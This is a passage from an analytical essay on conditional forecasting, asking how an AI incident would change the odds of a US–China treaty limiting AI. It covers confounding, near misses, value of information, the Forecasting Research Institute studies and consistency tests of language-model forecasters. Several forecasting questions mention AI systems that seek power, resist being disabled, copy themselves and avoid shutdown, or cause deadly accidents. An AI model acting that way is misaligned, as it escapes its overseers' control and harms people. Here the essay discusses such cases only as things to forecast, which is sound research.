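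Researchers cannot use a randomised trial to test whether a crisis causes cooperation. It would be unethical to cause 50 deaths to find out how diplomats react, and a trial needs many similar cases to compare. Only one pair of governments' signatures count for the model question, so a trial would produce a single yes-or-no result with nothing to compare it to.

People do choose some triggers. An organisation that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to politicians could draw lots to decide which of them see the demonstration first, and then compare how they vote. This would be a useful measure of how demonstrations affect individual politicians, but that is very different from how a disaster affects a treaty. Companies also have partial control over when capability milestones occur, since they decide when to train and announce their models. If a company delays an announcement because it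 expects governments to agree on limits soon, P(T|I) for that milestone will reflect what the company knew about the talks. Hanson's remedies could work here, at least if the company's staff were free to trade.

### Adding the confounder to the question

If a question writer worries that the pace of progress is distorting the comparison, they can ask about fast and slow progress separately. Forecasters would then estimate the probability of a treaty with and without an incident at each pace. In the opening example, they would answer 30% under fast progress and 5% under slow progress, with or without an incident, so the false gap would disappear. In the example with conflict, asking separately about calm and conflict recovers the hidden effect. Weighting the two equally gives 27.5% with an incident and 17.5% without, a difference of 10 points.

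The weights must be the overall probabilities of calm and conflict, because using their probabilities given an incident would reintroduce the confounding.

dynomight dislikes this repair because it depends on how the question defines the confounder, and because the question must include every factor that influences both events but none that they influence. The second requirement causes trouble for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2030 vote on the pace of progress looks like a convenient measure. But by then an incident may have slowed progress by frightening companies or regulators. Comparing only futures with the same vote would remove part of the effect that the question is meant to find. A measure taken before the trigger window opens, such as the length of software tasks that models can complete at the end of 2026, avoids this, but it says less about how fast AI will progress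 in 2028.

An imperfect measure removes only part of the error. Suppose an early indicator identifies the fast and slow worlds correctly 80% of the time. Among futures it labels fast, P(T|I) is 29% and P(T|not I) is 21%. Among those it labels slow, they are 20% and 7.5%. The average gap is about 10 points, down from almost 14, so the indicator removes only about a quarter of the error. Each additional yes-or-no factor also doubles the number of forecasts. Including both pace and conflict would require eight, of which at most one could be scored.

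### Near misses

Hanson has suggested that markets on elections should count only if the vote is nearly tied, since the winner is then close to random. The equivalent for AI is to compare disasters with failures that would have been disasters but for luck. For example, an AI system might shut down the power to a hospital district on a mild night, when the backup generators can cope, or during a heatwave, when they fail and 60 people die. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases. If three in four serious failures turn deadly in each world of the opening example, 86% of both the disasters and the near misses occur in the fast world. P(T) is 26% after either, which correctly shows that the deaths made no difference.

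This comparison can understate the effect of a crisis because near misses can frighten governments too. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war and still helped to produce a test ban. If a near miss raises the chance of a treaty by 8 points and a disaster raises it by 10, the comparison measures only the 2 points that the deaths added. dynomight makes a similar objection to using close elections as a comparison, since they may themselves cause riots that a clear result would have avoided.

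Near misses also become public only if a company or government discloses them. Governments that want a treaty may disclose more, which would confound the comparison again. The comparison would work best if the law required companies to report every serious failure, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Accidents of timing

Economists often test for causation by finding an outside event that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Wolfers and Zitzewitz apply this method to the 2004 election, when share prices and President Bush's chances of re-election rose and fell together. A simple regression implied that a Bush victory would raise share prices by about 20%, but bad economic news could have lowered both prices and his chances. On election day, leaked exit polls cut his chances by about 25 percentage points within hours, and shares fell by 1%, which implies that a victory would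 raise share prices by about 4%. When the actual count reversed the polls that night, the implied figure was 2.5%, so most of the apparent 20% effect had come from confounding.

They also show how to apply the method to events that may never happen, using five contracts. For the treaty question, the outside event might be a severe solar storm, which strikes at a time nobody chooses and could push an AI-run power grid into a deadly mistake. The contracts would pay on a storm, an incident, a treaty, a storm with an incident, and a storm with a treaty. Their prices give the estimate:

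effect = (P(T|storm) − P(T)) / (P(I|storm) − P(I))

If a storm raises the chance of an incident from 20% to 30% and the chance of a treaty from 14% to 16%, the effect of an incident on the chance of a treaty is 2/10, or 20 percentage points. But few treaty forecasts are even close to precise within one point, and an error of one point in the forecast chance of a treaty given a storm would change the estimated effect to 10 or 30 percentage points.

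The method also assumes that the storm affects the treaty only through the AI incident. A storm that blacked out cities in both countries might bring their governments together even without an AI incident. And if people blamed the weather for the deaths, the result would be weak evidence about an incident in which the AI was plainly at fault. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge this second limit, that the estimate covers only the cases the outside event causes.

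Forecasters can be asked about an accident two weeks before a scheduled US–China summit and about one two weeks after it. AI would be practically as dangerous in both cases. If they think the leaders are more likely to announce talks on binding limits at the summit in the first case, they believe that the accident itself raises the chance of talks. This comparison works only for steps that governments can take within weeks, so it can't be used for a treaty.

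### Asking for the counterfactual

The most direct approach is to ask forecasters the causal question: "If bad luck caused an AI accident that killed 50 people in 2028, with AI progress and US–China relations as you would otherwise expect them to be, how likely is a treaty by the end of 2032?" No event can resolve this question because, even if such an accident happened, nobody could observe the same world without it.

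Abaluck considers counterfactual forecasts more relevant to decisions than conditional ones, but notes that they depend heavily on the details of the policy. A forecast about an accident would depend just as much on the details of the accident, including whose system failed and who died. *Carroll Mechanisms* discusses a recent design for markets that settle without anyone verifying the outcome. It concludes that such markets reward honesty only if traders share a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they had the same information. Forecasters who disagree about how Beijing responds to pressure would often still disagree if they had the same information.

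Unscored answers are still useful alongside scored ones. The forecaster in the opening example would give 26% for a treaty after an incident and 17.5% for a treaty after an accident caused by luck. The 8.5-point difference comes from what an incident reveals about the world, and the forecaster can be asked to name the confounder behind it. Participants in the 2023 workshop were asked only for conditional forecasts of American compute restrictions, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between those forecasts they attributed to the catastrophe itself.

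## Whether conditional questions tell more than unconditional ones

An unconditional forecast of a treaty can change for several reasons, and the number alone does not show which. In the 100 futures used so far, P(I) is 20%, P(T|I) is 30% and P(T|not I) is 10%, so P(T) is 14%. Suppose P(T) rises to 18%. Any one of three changes would be enough to explain it:

| | P(I) | P(T\|I) | P(T\|not I) | P(T) | Futures with both an incident and a treaty |
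|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% | 6 |
| Incidents become more likely | 40% | 30% | 10% | 18% | 12 |
| Governments become readier to respond | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% | 10 |
| Ordinary diplomacy improves | 20% | 30% | 15% | 18% | 6 |

A group drafting treaty text for use after a crisis would want to know which change has happened. If incidents have become more likely, its work is twice as likely to be useful. If ordinary diplomacy has improved, its work is no more likely to be useful than before, and the group might do better to help with talks already under way.

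A second unconditional question, on whether an incident will happen, would show whether incidents have become more likely. But the probability of an incident, P(I), and the probability of a treaty, P(T), do not together determine the probability of a treaty if an incident occurs, P(T|I). Only a conditional forecast can therefore distinguish governments becoming readier to sign after an incident from diplomacy improving.

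### How much a trigger can tell

Forecasters need a way to choose among the many conditions they could attach to a question about a treaty. Value of information measures how much they expect the answer to one question to change their forecast of another. In the example, an incident would raise the forecast of a treaty by 16 percentage points, from 14% to 30%, and the absence of one would lower it by 4 points, to 10%. Weighted by the 20% chance of an incident and the 80% chance of none, the rise and the fall cancel out (0.20 × 16 = 0.80 × 4). This holds for any coherent forecaster, since one who expected their forecast to rise should raise it now. The expected size of the change, regardless of direction, is 6.4 points.

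McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, use a version based on the logarithmic scoring rule. For the treaty question it is:

VOI = P(I) × D(P(T|I), P(T)) + P(not I) × D(P(T|not I), P(T))

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the forecast before the news and q is the forecast after it. If q is right, D is the average improvement in the forecaster's score from switching from p to q. It is 0.0845 for a move from 14% to 30% and 0.0073 for a move from 14% to 10%, so:

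VOI = 0.20 × 0.0845 + 0.80 × 0.0073 = 0.0227

That number means little alone, so the study divides it by the maximum possible value, 0.405, which is the value of learning for certain whether the two countries sign. Learning whether an incident happens is worth 5.6% of that maximum.

The same comparison works for other triggers. The numbers in this table are again illustrative, and P(T) is 14% in every row.

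| Trigger | Chance of trigger | P(T) if it happens | P(T) if it does not | Average change in P(T) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident | 20% | 30% | 10% | 6.4 points | 5.6% |
| Extraordinary shock | 0.5% | 90% | 13.6% | 0.8 points | 1.8% |
| Formal US–China negotiations on limits begin | 30% | 30% | 7.1% | 9.6 points | 10% |

The extraordinary shock would move the forecast by 76 points, but it will almost certainly not happen, and forecasters would learn almost nothing from its absence. A question about it is therefore about a third as informative as one about the ordinary incident. A question about the opening of negotiations is almost twice as informative as the one about the incident. Both events raise the forecast to 30%, but negotiations are more likely, and their absence lowers the forecast more. Anyone who mainly wants to predict a treaty might learn more by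 asking about a diplomatic trigger than about a disaster.

With the rough numbers derived earlier from published forecasts (a 10% chance of an incident, a P(T) of 9%, and an incident that triples the chance of a treaty), the incident's share of the uncertainty about a treaty falls to about 3%. Someone who knew whether an incident was coming would still be very unsure about a treaty.

### The conditional trees study

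McCaslin and colleagues applied this measure to human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 21 experts, most of whom had professional experience in AI risk, and three superforecasters. In about an hour, each interviewee estimated the risk and then named events that would change the estimate if they happened by a set date, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's view. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

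The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated each one in about a minute, and the team used these ratings and other criteria to choose a shortlist. The same eight then had about 20 minutes for each shortlisted question. For comparison, they also rated ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which the team had chosen mainly for their large numbers of users.

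Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because most of the 13 interview questions in it were shortlisted for looking promising, whereas people on Metaculus and Manifold mostly pick questions that interest them for their own sake. It still shows that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is about something else.

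| Question | Origin | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that has sought power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence, by mid-2027 | Platforms | 0.28% |
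| The US restricts computing capacity, by 2050 | Platforms | 0.13% |

For the top-scoring question to resolve yes, AI must kill more than a million people within a year without any human intending it. A panel must then find, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance on average. Only seven of them rated the question, and its high score depends on one forecaster's strong opinion.

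The question about computing capacity covers any legal limit set by the federal government, a state or a city, so its low score doesn't show that a treaty would be uninformative. The score also doesn't show that the raters thought limits were useless, because a forecaster might believe both that limits reduce the danger and that governments would impose them only if the danger had grown. If the two effects cancel, the forecast doesn't change and the question scores zero.

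The method is more useful to a treaty forecaster than the ranking, because knowing whether an event occurred can help a lot in predicting extinction but little in predicting whether two governments will sign an agreement. The scores are also based on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and nobody has yet observed whether they do. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve.

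There is some reason to doubt those predictions. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life, but expected such an event to raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum and put the question about this event at the top of the 2030 list. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same person's answers to it had scored 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, people's quick and considered scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), although the correlation was 0.99 for the later questions.

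The 25% score is also an exception to the point about unlikely triggers. An unlikely trigger is worth asking about when the outcome is also unlikely and would probably come about through that trigger. Here the forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and put the risk of extinction at 10% if it happened. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%, half of the forecaster's total risk of 0.1%, so learning that the event had not happened would have roughly halved the forecast. The extraordinary shock in the treaty example accounts for less than half a percentage point of a 14% forecast, so it cannot matter as much.

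In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred noted that the experts appeared to consider extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also prompt governments to make AI safer, and Aldred saw no obvious reason to think the first effect larger. The top-scoring question avoids this issue by stipulating that the response fails, so answers to it cannot show how much of the predicted change came from the deaths and how much from the failure. In a tree built for treaties, forecasters would separate the two by estimating the chance of the disaster, then the chance of a treaty after it, and then the risk of extinction with and without that treaty.

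### Near-term events and long-running disagreements

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants sceptical of extreme AI risk and eleven concerned about it looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, not much closer than at the start.

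The participants estimated that one of the best questions they found would close the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one of its 20 percentage points. One of the strongest asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally said such demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. For the concerned group, the most informative questions were more often about progress in alignment research. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were not very informative for either group.

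This should lower expectations for capability milestones as triggers, since many of the milestones that are easiest to define are the kind that barely changed anyone's views. However, the project did not ask about treaties, and a benchmark result that doesn't change risk researchers' views could still alarm a minister. The participants also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI, and a good forecast of P(T|I) would directly address part of that disagreement.

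### Reading an unconditional series

Unconditional questions attract more forecasters and usually resolve. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). When the trigger is unlikely, the "if yes" half of a conditional pair is annulled far more often.

An unconditional question also produces a series of forecasts over time. An analyst can compare the forecasts shortly before and after a real incident, then check whether the change is larger than the forecast's usual movement over the same number of days. Economists call this an event study, and the election-night comparison by Wolfers and Zitzewitz was one. If a treaty forecast typically moves by 3 points in a week, a 4-point rise after an incident is weak evidence that the incident changed the forecast.

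Once a qualifying incident has happened, the "if" part is no longer hypothetical, and a coherent forecast of P(T) should jump to P(T|I). In the example, it would go from 14% to 30%. The jump is smaller than the conditional gap of 20 points because forecasters had already allowed for the possibility of an incident:

P(T|I) − P(T) = P(not I) × (P(T|I) − P(T|not I))

16 points = 0.80 × 20 points

If forecasters had thought an incident 80% likely, P(T) would have been 26% before it, and the same gap would have produced a jump of only 4 percentage points. An analyst who overlooked the high prior probability would conclude that the incident had hardly mattered. Calculating the gap from the jump requires a forecast of P(I) from just before the incident.

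P(T) should also drift from 14% towards 10% as months pass without an incident, even if nobody has changed their mind about governments. Part of any slow decline in a treaty forecast may therefore reflect the absence of a crisis.

The method has several weaknesses:

- Other news can arrive in the same week, and a summit or a new export control may move the forecast more than the incident does.
- On a question with two dozen forecasters, most may not return for weeks, so the published median can stay still while the few who are paying attention change their minds.
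- If reporters or officials reveal an incident gradually, no single day separates before from after.
- A jump shows how forecasters reacted, and they may be wrong about how governments will react. It also mixes what the incident causes with what it reveals, as a conditional forecast does.

The events of 2026 were too close together to allow many clean comparisons. A window from 29 July to 5 August would contain Anthropic's first disclosure and exclude the 21 July report of the coming US–China talks. A window for Bessent's remarks on a notification mechanism would have to close before the September summit opened a few days later, leaving slow forecasters almost no time to respond. The best series would be the Metaculus forecast of an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029, because it drew the most forecasters.

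Isolated readings of a forecast cannot replace a daily series. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast of a new international AI safety organisation before 2029 was 40%, as shown beside another question on the site, RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* (2023). By July 2026 it was 35%. In those nine months, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue, the deadline came closer, and new forecasters probably joined. Any or none of these could have caused the fall.

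Even a perfect daily record would not show why P(T) moved. The 2026 incidents did not meet the model question's threshold, so forecasters had no reason to move P(T) all the way to P(T|I). If P(T) had risen from 14% to 18% in the week after Anthropic's disclosure, the reason might have been that forecasters thought a serious incident was more likely, or that they thought governments were now readier to respond to one. Asking a conditional pair alongside the treaty question would have helped to separate these two explanations, both of which appear in the table that opened this section.

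### How well people and models forecast conditionals

All this assumes that conditional forecasts are informative. McCaslin and colleagues write that they do not know whether people make such forecasts accurately, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them.

The superforecasters' first answers often implied that the trigger and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The survey software detected such answers and prompted the forecasters to revise them.

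Breaking a question into parts can also change the answer. In early 2024, the team asked the superforecasters to consider all 16 combinations of four triggers, and seven replied. Their average forecast of extinction was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey the previous July. Most of the increase came from two people, who went from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change their overall forecasts. The exercise may have made those two think of dangers they had missed, or events in the months between may have worried them. It is too early to tell whether the new forecasts are better, because the outcome is so far off.

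Conditional questions that have resolved are more helpful, but they rarely test the gap. The TikTok pair on Metaculus yielded one score. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, by an employee of the funder Open Philanthropy, describes a larger set that the organisation commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind in early 2020. Forecasters predicted five American indicators, including GDP and total COVID deaths, for the end of 2022 and of 2024. They made each prediction twice, once assuming that Donald Trump would win the 2020 election and once assuming that he would not. Trump lost, so only the second prediction in each pair could be tested, and all ten results depend on one election and one pandemic.

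Researchers can test whether forecasts are coherent without waiting for outcomes, and AI models will answer the thousands of questions that such tests need. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on the models of that time. One check used the equation for P(T) that appears throughout these examples. OpenAI's o1-mini failed it on 47% of the question sets built from forecasting platforms and 45% of those built from news articles. An error counted as a failure if it was at least about as bad as giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

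Another check was whether P(I) × P(T|I) equals the forecast that both events happen. Models that did well on it also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation of 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The check based on the equation for P(T) was a much poorer guide to accuracy, with corresponding correlations of 0.20 and −0.11. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies that equation perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more coherent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

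Those models are old, but newer ones still give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. If a model gave an incident a 20% chance, an incident with a treaty 8%, and an incident without one 14%, a gambler could buy the first bet for 20 cents, sell the other two for 22, and keep 2 cents whatever happened. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked against the most coherent model and 20% against the least coherent. More coherent models were generally more accurate.

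Incoherence grew when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt included a news headline about the company. Andrews and Sarkar did not test conditional questions, but a treaty forecast also links two events and requires plenty of news. Anyone who uses a model to forecast P(T|I) should at least ask it separately for the other numbers in the equation and check whether they are consistent.

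### Which question to ask

An unconditional question is better for someone who needs to know only whether limits are coming. A company planning a data centre, for example, would face the same cap on training runs whether the cap followed a disaster or years of diplomacy. Unconditional questions are also better for comparing forecasters' records and for following opinion from month to month. If the trigger is almost certain or almost impossible, a conditional question usually adds little.

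A conditional question is better when someone must act before the trigger and the right action depends on what would follow it. A group deciding whether to draft treaty text for a crisis cannot wait for an event study, because its results would come only after the crisis had begun. The trigger should have a substantial chance of happening, and forecasters should have some reason to expect that a treaty's probability differs greatly depending on whether it does.

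Where forecasters are scarce, three questions are enough. Two of them, P(I) and P(T), are unconditional and can draw on the larger crowd. The third is P(T|I), and the equation then supplies the missing number:

P(T|not I) = (0.14 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 10%

Forecasters should estimate P(T|I) directly rather than derive it from P(T|not I), even though the "if no" forecast is much more likely to be scored and most estimates of P(T|I) never will be. When an incident is unlikely, deriving P(T|I) magnifies any error in P(T|not I). With a 20% chance of an incident, putting P(T|not I) one point too high makes the derived P(T|I) 4 points too low, and with a 5% chance it would be 19 points too low. Estimating P(T|I) directly is safer because, at the same 20% chance, putting it 10 points too high makes the derived P(T|not I) only 2.5 points too low.
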